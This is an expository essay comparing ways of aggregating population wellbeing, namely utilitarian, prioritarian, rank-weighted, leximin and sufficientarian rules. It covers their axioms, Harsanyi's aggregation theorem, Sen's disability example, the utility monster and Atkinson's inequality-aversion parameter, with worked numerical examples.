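# Aggregating population wellbeing: utilitarian, prioritarian, sufficientarian and leximin rules

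## What an aggregation rule decides

An aggregation rule ranks outcomes from better to worse, using a number for each person's wellbeing in each outcome. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function and apply it to taxation, health policy and climate policy. Philosophers debate the same rules under the names utilitarianism, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism. The oldest, utilitarianism, adds everyone's wellbeing together. Most of the others favour people who are badly off, to differing degrees.

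In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim (2022) describe the procedure in two steps. An analyst first converts each possible outcome of a policy, including people's incomes, illnesses and hours of leisure, into a list of wellbeing numbers, and then applies a rule that ranks the lists. Many rules are possible, and the first step does not determine which one to use.

### What the numbers stand for

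A wellbeing level is a number for how well a person's life goes, usually over the whole lifetime. It differs from income because a thousand dollars may improve one person's life far more than another's, and the wellbeing level should already reflect that difference. The poverty measures discussed below use income in practice, but their arithmetic is the same.

This section assumes that wellbeing numbers are comparable between people, so that a level of 4, or a rise from 4 to 5, means the same for everyone. (Some rules require less comparability.) It also assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. The total and the mean then give the same ranking, but they can disagree when the population grows or shrinks. Poverty counts and rates can diverge in a similar way. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, report that the share of people in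 Sub-Saharan Africa living below $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million.

The instruction "maximize the population's wellbeing" is complete when the population is one person, or when a single option is best for everyone. Otherwise one person's gain comes with another's loss, and the instruction doesn't specify how to weigh them. An aggregation rule specifies how much one person must gain to justify a given loss to another.

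### One example, several winners

Suppose a decision-maker has four options for four people, with wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. For the threshold rules, let 5 count as enough.

| Option | Levels | Total | Sum of square roots | Lowest level | People at 5 or more | Total gap below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 10, 10 | 25 | 9.32 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3, 4, 8, 9 | 24 | 9.56 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
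| C | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 17 | 8.24 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2, 5, 5, 6 | 18 | 8.34 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The sum rule, which is the utilitarian one, scores each outcome by

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the first person's level, w₂ the second's, and so on. Option A wins by a single point over B. Moving from B to A costs the first person 2 units and brings the two best-off people 3 between them, and for this rule nothing else about the move matters.

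The priority-weighted rule, which is the prioritarian one, transforms each level before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g must rise with wellbeing, but by less and less, so that an extra unit counts for less the better off its recipient is. If g is the square root, for example, raising the first person from 1 to 3 adds 0.73 to the score, while the gains at the top, from 8 to 10 and from 9 to 10, add only 0.50 together, so B ranks above A.

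Each suitable function gives its own priority-weighted rule. A common family sets the weight on an extra unit equal to the person's level raised to the power −α, where α is the inequality-aversion parameter. At α = 0, every unit has the same weight, which gives the sum rule. The square root corresponds to α = ½, and at α = 4 the winner changes from B to C. So "give priority to the worse off" does not determine which option wins until someone chooses α, and a separate literature addresses that choice.

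A rank-weighted rule, or generalized Gini, attaches the weights to people's places in the order instead of to their levels:

k₁ × (lowest level) + k₂ × (second lowest) + … + kₙ × (highest)

with each weight positive and smaller than the one before. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, B scores 49, A 46, C 41 and D 39. The winner is B again, but for a different reason. Here a person's weight depends on how many others are worse off, and it can change when nothing in that person's own life has changed.

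Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest level, min(w₁, …, wₙ), and so picks C. It leaves many ties. For example, it ranks (2, 5) and (2, 9) equally, although the second is better for someone and worse for nobody. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off when the worst off are level, then the third, and so on. It also picks C. Compared with B, C raises the lowest level from 3 to 4 and lowers the two highest from 8 and 9 to 4 and 5. Adler and Norheim point out that leximin, unlike the rules above, is a procedure that no numerical score can summarize.

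That leaves the threshold, or sufficientarian, rules. The core version, as Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, formalize it, counts heads:

the number of people with wᵢ ≥ z

where z is the level that counts as enough. D wins, with three people at 5 or above. But a headcount is only one way to use a line. Foster and colleagues' family of poverty measures, first published in 1984, takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, raises it to a power p, and averages over the whole population:

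(1/n) × the sum, over everyone below z, of ((z − wᵢ)/z)ᵖ

Lower values are better. With p = 0, the measure is the share of people below the line, and D ranks first. With p = 1, it measures the gap below the line, and B, C and D tie because each has a total shortfall of 3 units. With p = 2, large shortfalls count disproportionately, and C ranks first.

Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) distinguish further versions of sufficientarianism in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, using grades of what people are able to do and be instead of wellbeing numbers. Under the simplest, an option passes only if everyone has enough. All four options in the example fail, so they tie. Another version minimizes the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on, which favours C.

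So "use a threshold" does not fully specify a rule. The level of the threshold must also be chosen, because the headcount favours C at 4 instead of 5, and A at 10. Basili and colleagues call the literature "remarkably elusive" about how to identify the threshold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out another version, a two-stage rule that avoids the crudest feature of the headcount. The first stage treats everyone above the line as if they were exactly on it and adds up the transformed levels, as a priority-weighted rule does. The second stage compares the plain total of wellbeing above the line, but only if two outcomes tie at the first. With square roots as the transformation and a line at 5, C wins narrowly, at 8.24 against 8.20 for B.

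### Five conditions on a rule

A single example cannot settle much, because a defender of any rule can construct another that favors it. Theorists therefore state general conditions, called axioms, and work out which rules meet them.

Strong Pareto requires that an outcome rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so (3, 4, 8, 10) must rank above (3, 4, 8, 9). The headcount violates this condition because the count doesn't change when someone already over the line gains. It also violates a weaker condition that applies only when everybody gains. If the line is at 5 and all four people rise from 1 to 4, the count stays at zero.

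Anonymity requires that it not matter who has which level of wellbeing, so (1, 4, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 4, 10) must be ranked as equally good. Every rule in this section meets this condition.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving a fixed amount of wellbeing from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, (7, 5, 25, 5) must rank above (10, 2, 25, 5), because 3 units have passed from the first person to the second. The sum rule ranks the two equally, since both total 42. The headcount can even rank such a transfer as a loss. In an example from Alcantud and colleagues, the line is at ½ and two people have ⅝ and 0. A transfer of ¼ brings them to ⅜ and ¼, which leaves nobody over the line.

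Separability requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the wellbeing of people whom the choice does not affect. Rank-weighted rules can violate this. Suppose a rule multiplies the wellbeing of the worst-off of three people by 3, the next by 2 and the best-off by 1, then adds the results. One option gives the first two people 1 and 10, the other gives them 3 and 5, and the third person has 4 in both. The scores are 21 and 22, so the second option is better. If the third person has 0 in both options, the scores become 12 and 11, and the first option is better. Adler and Norheim stress that separability has a practical advantage, because it lets an analyst leave out everyone whom the policy does not affect.

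Continuity requires that a strict ranking survive sufficiently small changes in people's levels. Counting the people who have enough violates this condition. If the two people at 5 in option D drop to 4.99, the number with enough falls from three to one, and D ranks behind both A and B. Leximin also violates it, since (4, 9) beats (4, 5) but (3.99, 9) loses to (4, 5). Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, defend continuity because nobody can measure wellbeing precisely, so a measurement error may reverse the ranking under a rule that lacks it. Alcantud and colleagues reply that a jump at the threshold may be what someone who believes in thresholds wants to express. That is a fair ethical reply, but it does little to help someone who has to apply the rule to survey data.

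| Rule | Strong Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity | First in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | no | yes | yes | A |
| Priority-weighted (square root) | yes | yes | yes | yes | B |
| Rank-weighted (4, 3, 2, 1) | yes | yes | no | yes | B |
| Maximin | no | no | no | yes | C |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | C |
| Headcount | no | no | yes | no | D |
| Total gap | no | no | yes | yes | B, C and D tie |
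| Squared gap | no | fails above the line | yes | yes | C |
| Two-stage threshold | yes | fails above the line | yes | no | C |

Only the priority-weighted row has a yes in every column, and adding other kinds of rules to the table would not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that any rule satisfying Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity must be priority-weighted. Someone who rejects priority weighting therefore has to say which condition to drop, and defenders of the other rules do have candidates. The proof does not determine α, so a rule can be almost indistinguishable from the sum, or very close to leximin, and still satisfy every condition.

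### Neglect and gaming

Trying to maximize one of these scores can go wrong in two ways. The first is neglect, where some people lose out because the rule gives their interests little or no weight, even though the data are right and the decision-maker follows the rule correctly. The second is gaming, which here means raising the score, intentionally or not, without helping anyone.

Each rule neglects different people. The sum neglects the person at 1 in option A. Leximin neglects everyone except the worst off, because it ranks their slightest gain above any benefit to people above them. Priority weighting reduces both problems but removes neither. If the score adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing levels, one person's fall from 4 to 1 lowers the score by 1 point, and seven people rising from 9 to 10 are enough to offset this.

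An official who works to reduce the poverty headcount will tend to help the least poor first and neglect the people furthest below the poverty line. *Poverty Measures*, Morduch's chapter in a United Nations handbook, explains that small sums carry people just under the line across it, while the poorest need far more before the count changes. This is a fault in the rule rather than gaming, because the people who cross the line really are better off, and more careful bookkeeping will not fix it.

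Some poverty statistics can be gamed by making people worse off. One example is the average shortfall among the poor alone, which Morduch discusses alongside the statistics above. With a poverty line at 5 and two poor people at 1 and 4, the average shortfall is 2.5. If the second person reaches 5, only the poorer person is counted and the average rises to 4, so poverty appears to have deepened because someone escaped it. Conversely, an official could improve the figure by pushing a person from 5 down to 4. Dividing the total shortfall by the whole population instead of by the number of poor people removes this flaw.

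Data errors can also distort the result, especially under rules that give the most priority to the worst off. Surveys often contain a few households with incomes implausibly close to zero. Morduch calculates that under the squared gap, a dollar recorded for someone at 5% of the poverty line moves the index 9.5 times as much as a dollar for someone at 90% of it. Correcting a few bad records can therefore make extreme poverty appear to fall.

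A headcount or poverty gap computed only from the living can fall because poor people die sooner than others, even if nobody manipulates the figures. Foster and colleagues discuss the economist Ravi Kanbur's question of whether this is a legitimate decrease in poverty. In 2007, Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee proposed keeping a poor person who dies early in the data, at the low income she could have expected, until she would have reached a normal lifespan. Foster and colleagues find the idea attractive but hard to carry out, since someone has to estimate how many years of life she lost to poverty and what she would have earned in them.

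## The case for the sum, from Edgeworth to Harsanyi, 1881 to 1955

Utilitarians added up wellbeing for well over a century before anyone gave a proper argument for doing so. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affected. John Stuart Mill called the general happiness a good to "the aggregate of all persons". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds that Bentham did not try to justify the summing and that Mill barely committed to it explicitly. Economists adopted the rule anyway because it turned questions about who should have what into problems they could solve with calculus.

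### Money and wellbeing

The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879, reprinted in his book *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881) how to divide a fixed stock of "means", chiefly wealth for consumption, to maximize total pleasure. He assumed that each further unit of means adds less pleasure than the one before. If the stock is handed out in small portions, each to whoever would gain most from it, someone who has just received a portion gains less from another, so the next one goes to somebody else. People who are equally capable of pleasure therefore end up with equal shares.

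Arthur Pigou made this a standard economic case for redistribution. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he argued that moving income from a rich person to a poor person of similar temperament must raise total satisfaction, because the money then meets a more intense want.

Suppose a person's wellbeing is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. One person has $1,000 and another has $64,000, so their wellbeing levels are 1 and 8, for a total of 9. If the richer person gives the poorer one $15,000, they have $49,000 and $16,000, their levels are 7 and 4, and the total rises to 11. The total is highest, at about 11.40, when each has $32,500, so the sum rule favours equal incomes.

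But all the egalitarianism here comes from what money does for people. Compare wellbeing levels of 4 and 7 with levels of 5 and 6. Both pairs total 11, so the sum rule ranks them equally, although the second is more equal. The priority-weighted rule with square roots ranks the second pair higher, by 4.69 to 4.65. It does so even though levels of 5 and 6 require incomes of only 25 and 36 thousand dollars, so 4 of the original 65 thousand could be lost in the transfer.

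Economists use the term diminishing marginal utility for the fact that an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer. Prioritarians add diminishing moral weight, the view that a gain in wellbeing itself counts for less the better off a person is. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are drawn as a curve that flattens out. An analyst who applies such a curve to incomes may have measured how much money helps people, made a moral judgment about inequality, or both.

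Pigou's condition of "similar temperament" also matters a great deal. Edgeworth did not assume it. His rule for people who differ was that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means". In an earlier book, as Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, explains, he had modelled each being's pleasure as

k × (f(y) − f(β))

where y is the amount of stimulus the being receives, β is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and f rises ever more slowly. The multiplier k is the being's capacity for pleasure, and Edgeworth tied it to a supposed "order of evolution". A gorilla then famous as Mr. Pongo was not to count for one. Edgeworth extended the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes.

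Baccini argues that Edgeworth designed the model to justify such hierarchies, whereas an older reading holds that he added them to a neutral theory. The formula works just as well if k is the same for everyone. But it gives anyone who wants a larger share a reason to claim a finer sensibility, and Edgeworth's guesses about who had one followed the prejudices of his time.

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins argued that observation can reveal what a person prefers, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He therefore held that the claim that a pound does more for the poor than for the rich was a value judgment, not a scientific finding. Many economists stopped making such comparisons, without which wellbeing can't be added up across people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends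 the comparisons using Edgeworth's idea of a just-perceivable increment of pleasure, which Edgeworth treated as equal for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out the drawback that a more sensitive person then gains more wellbeing from the same rise in income.

### An equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi, an economist, approached the problem through the theory of risk. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to derive numbers, called utilities, from a ranking of gambles. The best outcome for a person has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. An outcome in between has a utility of 0.7 if having it for certain is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

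For this to work, her ranking of gambles has to meet four conditions. It must cover every pair of gambles and be transitive. Mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third must not change which of the two is better. And if one gamble is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst must be better than the middle one, and some other mixture must be worse. Given these conditions, one gamble is better than another exactly when it has higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

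Harsanyi (1953) applied this to morality in a two-page paper, *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*. He proposed that one outcome is morally better than another when an observer with an equal chance of being each person would rationally prefer it. The observer would take on the tastes and other traits of whoever she became, along with their circumstances. William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945.

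In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account, the observer treats an outcome for four people as a lottery with a one-in-four chance of each position. If she is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, she values it at a quarter of the sum of the four utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also require that, on the supposition that she is a particular person, she rank prospects by how good they are for that person. Harsanyi made this requirement explicit only later. Each utility she averages is therefore the person's own, apart from the choice of zero and unit. So she ranks outcomes by average utility and, since the population is fixed, by total utility.

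In the earlier example, the wellbeing levels were (1, 4, 10, 10) in option A and (3, 4, 8, 9) in option B. If the observer's utilities equal these levels, her average utility is 6.25 in A and 6 in B, so she chooses A, as the sum rule does. If she is cautious about her own wellbeing, and her utility is the square root of the level, the averages are 2.33 for A and 2.39 for B, so she chooses B. Her ranking is then priority-weighted, even though she has met every condition of rationality on the list.

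One can also doubt that the observer's preferences determine what is morally better. People may take gambles with their own lives that they would have no right to impose on others, and when losses fall on different people, nobody has taken a gamble. John Rawls later used a similar device to argue for maximin, and Harsanyi strongly objected. Harsanyi's other main argument does not use an observer.

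### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, stated his premises in terms of preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, restates them in terms of what is better:

1. For each person, the ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory.
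2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same conditions.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.

The last premise, usually called ex ante Pareto, is strong Pareto applied to gambles. Harsanyi derived from these premises that overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities.

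The short proof for two people follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's approach. The two people are Maya and Leo, and each one's utility runs from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best). Let V(a, b) be the overall utility of an outcome in which Maya's utility is a and Leo's is b, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

Consider two ways of using a fair coin. On the first, heads gives Maya a and Leo b, and tails gives both of them 0. On the second, heads gives Maya a and Leo 0, and tails gives Maya 0 and Leo b. Maya has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Leo has an even chance of b or 0 either way. The two plans are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Since overall goodness obeys expected utility theory too,

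½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and because V(0, 0) is 0,

V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Maya's and Leo's contributions have come apart. Now hold Leo at 0. By the definition of utility, having a for certain is as good for Maya as a chance a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Leo is unaffected, so these are equally good overall as well, and V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Leo. Writing m for V(1, 0) and l for V(0, 1) gives

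V(a, b) = m × a + l × b.

The argument assumes that any outcome for Maya can be combined with any outcome for Leo, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that versions of the theorem hold without this assumption. In 1952, Marcus Fleming proved a separate theorem that Harsanyi also relied on. It derives an additive formula from separability and some technical conditions, without using gambles.

The argument depends most on the step with the two coin plans, which is also the easiest step to resist. Let a and b both be 1. The first plan guarantees that Maya and Leo fare alike, while the second guarantees that one of them gets the best outcome and the other the worst. Someone who cares about equality in the final result will prefer the first plan, and must then reject ex ante Pareto.

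The proof does not require m to equal l, either. Each person's utility scale runs from their own worst to their own best, which may be far apart for Maya and close together for Leo. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Anonymity solves this problem if wellbeing is comparable between people. Swapping two people's wellbeing levels must then leave the outcome equally good, so the same function from wellbeing to utility can be used for everyone.

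Harsanyi thought he also had an answer to people who, like Robbins, doubted such comparisons. He argued that a moral person must act as if she compared people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even where the evidence is too thin to fix them. The weights m and l amount to a comparison. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to choose them, and Robbins would have called that choice a value judgment.

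### Whether utility measures wellbeing

Amartya Sen, in the 1970s, and later John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent how good gambles are for people, whereas utilitarians add up wellbeing. These numbers rise and fall with wellbeing, but they may be a curved function of it.

If utility is the square root of wellbeing, for example, an even chance of level 0 or level 10 is only as good for a person as level 2.5 for certain. The theorem's premises can all still hold, and adding up the utilities then gives the priority-weighted rule with square roots. Under that rule, the unequal outcome (0, 10) is as good as (2.5, 2.5). So the theorem ties caution about risk to aversion to inequality, and the plain sum follows only if there is no reason for caution about risks to wellbeing.

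In 1951, four years before Harsanyi's theorem, Kenneth Arrow warned against letting "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income. Broome, who quotes this passage, thinks that the theorem, combined with the Pigou-Dalton principle, is by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism.

Harsanyi replied that utilities show how much subjective importance a person attaches to various goals, and that refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Broome finds little in this reply beyond a confusion over the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for a number that represents preferences. That seems right, because the importance someone gives a goal when gambling may partly reflect a dislike of the gamble.

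Another defence of the sum holds that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as its expected wellbeing. Broome calls this Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work. It makes utility a linear function of wellbeing, as Harsanyi needed. But it also implies that a sure level of 5 is no better than an even chance of 0 or 10, which most people would find hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support for the hypothesis. Given the theorem and impartiality, the correct attitude to risk must be the same for everyone, and if only one attitude is correct, neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This is suggestive at best, since someone who finds caution reasonable can accept that the right degree is hard to determine.

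Broome has a better argument, which starts from the plausible idea that one amount of wellbeing is larger than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. Utilities determine how gains and losses weigh against each other within one person's gambles, and by Harsanyi's theorem the same numbers determine how they weigh between people. If one scale determines both, there is good reason to treat it as the scale of wellbeing. Broome thinks that prioritarians can reject this conclusion, but that they would then need another account of how to measure wellbeing.

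Greaves goes further and questions whether there was any fact about the size of differences in wellbeing for Harsanyi to get wrong. She compares wellbeing to the size of boxes. Everyone can agree which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She suggests that before the 1940s the size of differences in wellbeing similarly had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was free to give it one by using gambles. On this view, the dispute with Sen and Weymark is a minor one about the meaning of words.

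Prioritarians can point to other ways of settling it. One is to ask whether a change from one life to another is a bigger improvement than some other change, and to build a scale from the answers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the most general method, because it places no substantive constraints on the comparisons. Other methods have assumptions built in. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition would have to benefit to balance a benefit to one person in another, but building a scale from the answers presupposes that wellbeing should be added across people.

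Harsanyi's theorem is a reason to add wellbeing numbers if they came from people's judgments about gambles and the analyst has justified the weights. Answers to a survey question on a scale from 0 to 10 did not come from such judgments, so the theorem is no reason to add the answers themselves rather than, say, their square roots.

### People who gain little from resources

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much wellbeing from any income as somebody else does. Suppose, for example, that there are 20 units of income to divide between them, and that the disabled person's wellbeing is the square root of income and the other person's is twice the square root.

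| Income: other person, disabled person | Wellbeing: other person, disabled person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 4 | 8, 2 | 10 |
| 10, 10 | 6.32, 3.16 | 9.49 |
| 4, 16 | 4, 4 | 8 |

The sum rule gives the disabled person 4 units of income and the other person 16, because this division maximizes total wellbeing. The disabled person would be worse off even with equal incomes, and the rule also gives them only a quarter as much income. Sen proposed the opposite requirement, that someone worse off at every level of income should receive more income.

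To satisfy Sen's requirement in this case, a prioritarian needs a fairly strong priority for the worse off. With square roots as the transformation (α = ½), the disabled person still receives only about 7.7 of the 20 units. Incomes become equal at α = 1, and the disabled person gets the larger share only when α is above 1.

Utilitarians can fairly reply that the example assumes a special kind of disadvantage. A disability can lower someone's wellbeing without lowering what an extra unit of income does for them. If it subtracts 2 from their wellbeing at every income, the sum rule divides income equally. If it creates urgent needs that money can meet, the rule gives the disabled person more. Edgeworth noticed that getting more pleasure from a given amount of means and getting more from an additional unit "may not go together". In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert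 and Donaldson (1999) likewise stress that indifference to how a fixed total of wellbeing is spread does not imply indifference to income inequality or special needs.

The sum rule's verdict also depends on which options are available. Suppose that a wheelchair costs 4 units and lets the disabled person benefit from income as much as the other person does. Buying it and dividing the remaining 16 units equally brings both people to 5.66, and the total of 11.31 is higher than for any division in the table. The sum rule would favour buying the wheelchair at any price below 7.5 units. This is a good answer where an effective aid exists, but it offers nothing to the people the sum rule neglects, those whose condition no aid can improve.

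Edgeworth also argued that as resources shrink towards famine, the best division approaches equality even between people with unequal capacities for pleasure, because no refined pleasure can make up for extreme privation. Abba Lerner, in *The Economics of Control* (1944), argued that if nobody can tell who benefits more from income, an equal division gives the highest expected total. Lerner's argument undermines most of Edgeworth's hierarchy, since Edgeworth was guessing at people's capacities. It doesn't apply to Sen's disabled person, whose disadvantage is plain to see.

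### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave an extreme version of this worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a creature that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximizing the sum would require everyone else to give what they have to the monster.

The sum rule can still give the monster nearly everything when returns diminish. Suppose the monster lives among 100 ordinary people, everyone's wellbeing again depends on the square root of their resources, and the monster gets 100 times as much wellbeing from any given amount as an ordinary person does. The sum rule assigns it 99% of the resources. The priority-weighted rule with square roots gives it about 18%, and at α = 1 it gets the same share as anyone else.

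One utilitarian reply is that no such creature exists, and that human beings are similar enough that maximizing the sum would spread resources widely. That may be enough for designing a tax system, but it doesn't show that the rule is correct. The reply is also harder to accept once other animals count, because human beings are the utility monsters in Edgeworth's comparison with Mr. Pongo.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), questioned the intuition instead. He argued that nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than an ordinary one, so people probably picture a greedy creature having a very good time, and rightly think this would not justify ruining everyone else. His reply is somewhat persuasive against Nozick's extreme case, but much less so against a monster that benefits only two or three times as much as other people, and Sen's example needs only a factor of two.

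Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), changes the utility monster's starting point. If it begins in immense suffering, and resources relieve that suffering very efficiently, giving it a great deal no longer seems outrageous. This shows that efficiency alone doesn't explain the objection to the original case. But a prioritarian would also help the suffering monster, because it is the worst-off individual. The prioritarian can add that giving so much to the original monster seemed objectionable because it was already so well off.

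## Atkinson's inequality-aversion parameter, 1970, and how its value is chosen

The priority-weighted rule gave Nozick's utility monster about 18% of the resources at α = ½ and no more than anyone else at α = 1. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a reason for their choice of α. Economists introduced the parameter to measure income inequality, and most estimates of it still concern income.

### From Dalton to Atkinson

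Hugh Dalton, in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), argued that inequality matters to economists because it lowers total welfare. He proposed dividing the total welfare a society would have if its income were divided equally by the total it actually has. In the earlier example, two people have $1,000 and $64,000, and each person's wellbeing is the square root of their income in thousands. Their total wellbeing would be 11.40 with equal incomes and is actually 9, so Dalton's ratio is 1.27. If an analyst adds 10 points to each person's wellbeing at every income, the ratio drops to 1.08, even though money makes exactly the same difference to people as before.

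Serge-Christophe Kolm, in *The Optimal Production of Social Justice* (1969), and Anthony Atkinson, in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), avoided this problem by measuring the loss in income instead of welfare. They looked for the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Atkinson called this the equally distributed equivalent. In the example, the average square root is 4.5, which corresponds to an income of $20,250. The mean income is $32,500, so if the two people shared equally, they could give up 38% of their combined income without lowering their total wellbeing. That percentage is the Atkinson index, and adding 10 points to everyone's wellbeing doesn't change it.

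Atkinson also showed when the value of α does not affect how two distributions rank. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income received by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. If two distributions have the same mean and one curve lies above the other everywhere, every rule that gives diminishing weight to extra income ranks the distribution with the higher curve first. If the curves cross, some of these rules rank one distribution first and some the other. Any single index of inequality then contains a judgment about whose income matters more, and Atkinson wanted people to state it openly as a number.

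### The isoelastic function

Suppose that the relative weight of two people depends only on the ratio of their levels. Someone at 2 then has the same priority over someone at 4 as someone at 4 has over someone at 8. Each doubling must divide the weight by the same factor, and only powers behave this way, so the weight on an extra unit at level w is

w^(−α)

up to a constant. Doubling the level halves the weight at α = 1 and quarters it at α = 2. The name "isoelastic" refers to the fact that a 1% rise in the level lowers the weight by about α% wherever on the scale it happens.

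The weight is the slope of the transformation g, so integrating it gives

g(w) = w^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1

g(w) = ln w if α = 1

At α = ½ this is twice the square root, and the factor of two has no effect on rankings. To find the equally distributed equivalent, E, set g(E) equal to the average of g over everybody and solve:

E = [(w₁^(1−α) + … + wₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 1, E is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n levels. The calculation for option A in the earlier example, with levels of 1, 4, 10 and 10, is as follows.

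| α | Quantity to average | Its average in A | E for A | Loss compared with the mean | E for B (3, 4, 8, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | √w | 2.33 | 5.43 | 13% | 5.71 |
| 1 | ln w | 1.50 | 4.47 | 28% | 5.42 |
| 2 | −1/w | −0.36 | 2.76 | 56% | 4.88 |

Option B overtakes option A at an α of about 0.25. The equally distributed equivalent is easier to interpret than the sum of transformed levels, because it is a level on the original scale. At α = 1, option A is as good as everyone having a level of 4.47.

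As α grows, E falls towards the lowest level, m. For α above 1, the formula averages the numbers w^(−(α−1)), of which the worst-off person's is the largest. The average can't exceed that number, and it can't be less than that number divided by n. It follows that E lies between

m and m × n^(1/(α−1))

and the second factor shrinks to 1 as α increases. In option A, where m is 1, E is 1.17 at α = 10 and 1.03 at α = 50. In the limit the score is the maximin score. The rankings approach leximin, since every positive α places (2, 9) above (2, 5).

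In a large population, even a high α can give results far from maximin. If one person is at 1 and 68 million people are at 10, E is about 7.4 at α = 10. At any finite α, enough small gains to better-off people can outweigh a gain to the worst off.

Kolm and the economist Robert Pollak studied a different form, in which the relative weight of two people depends on the difference between their levels instead of the ratio. The weight is exp(−κw), where κ (kappa) is the aversion parameter, and

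E = −(1/κ) × ln[(exp(−κw₁) + … + exp(−κwₙ)) / n]

With κ = 0.25, option A has an E of 4.46, almost the same as under the isoelastic form at α = 1. If everybody then gains 10 units, the Kolm-Pollak equivalent rises by exactly 10, to 14.46, and stays 1.79 below the mean. The isoelastic equivalent rises to 15.75, only 0.50 below the mean, because levels of 11 and 20 are proportionally much closer together than levels of 1 and 10.

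Kolm called the view that equal additions leave inequality unchanged "leftist", and the view that equal percentage increases leave it unchanged "rightist". Kolm-Pollak works with negative levels and any choice of zero, whereas the isoelastic form needs a true zero because it relies on ratios. But κ, unlike α, depends on the unit, so an analyst who switches from years to months must divide κ by 12.

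### Unequal income and unequal wellbeing

Atkinson applied his function to incomes. For incomes, α combines the rate at which the marginal utility of money diminishes, which economists usually write as μ, with any extra priority for people whose lives go worse.

Suppose that wellbeing equals income to the power 1 − μ, with μ between 0 and 1, and that a priority-weighted rule then applies α to wellbeing. The weight on an extra dollar falls with income at the rate

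μ + α(1 − μ)

When both parameters are ½, the combined figure is 0.75. A prioritarian with these values gives dollars the same weights as a utilitarian who thinks μ is 0.75, so we can't tell them apart by their choices about money. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, or levels off even faster, the combined figure also depends on the income at which wellbeing is zero.

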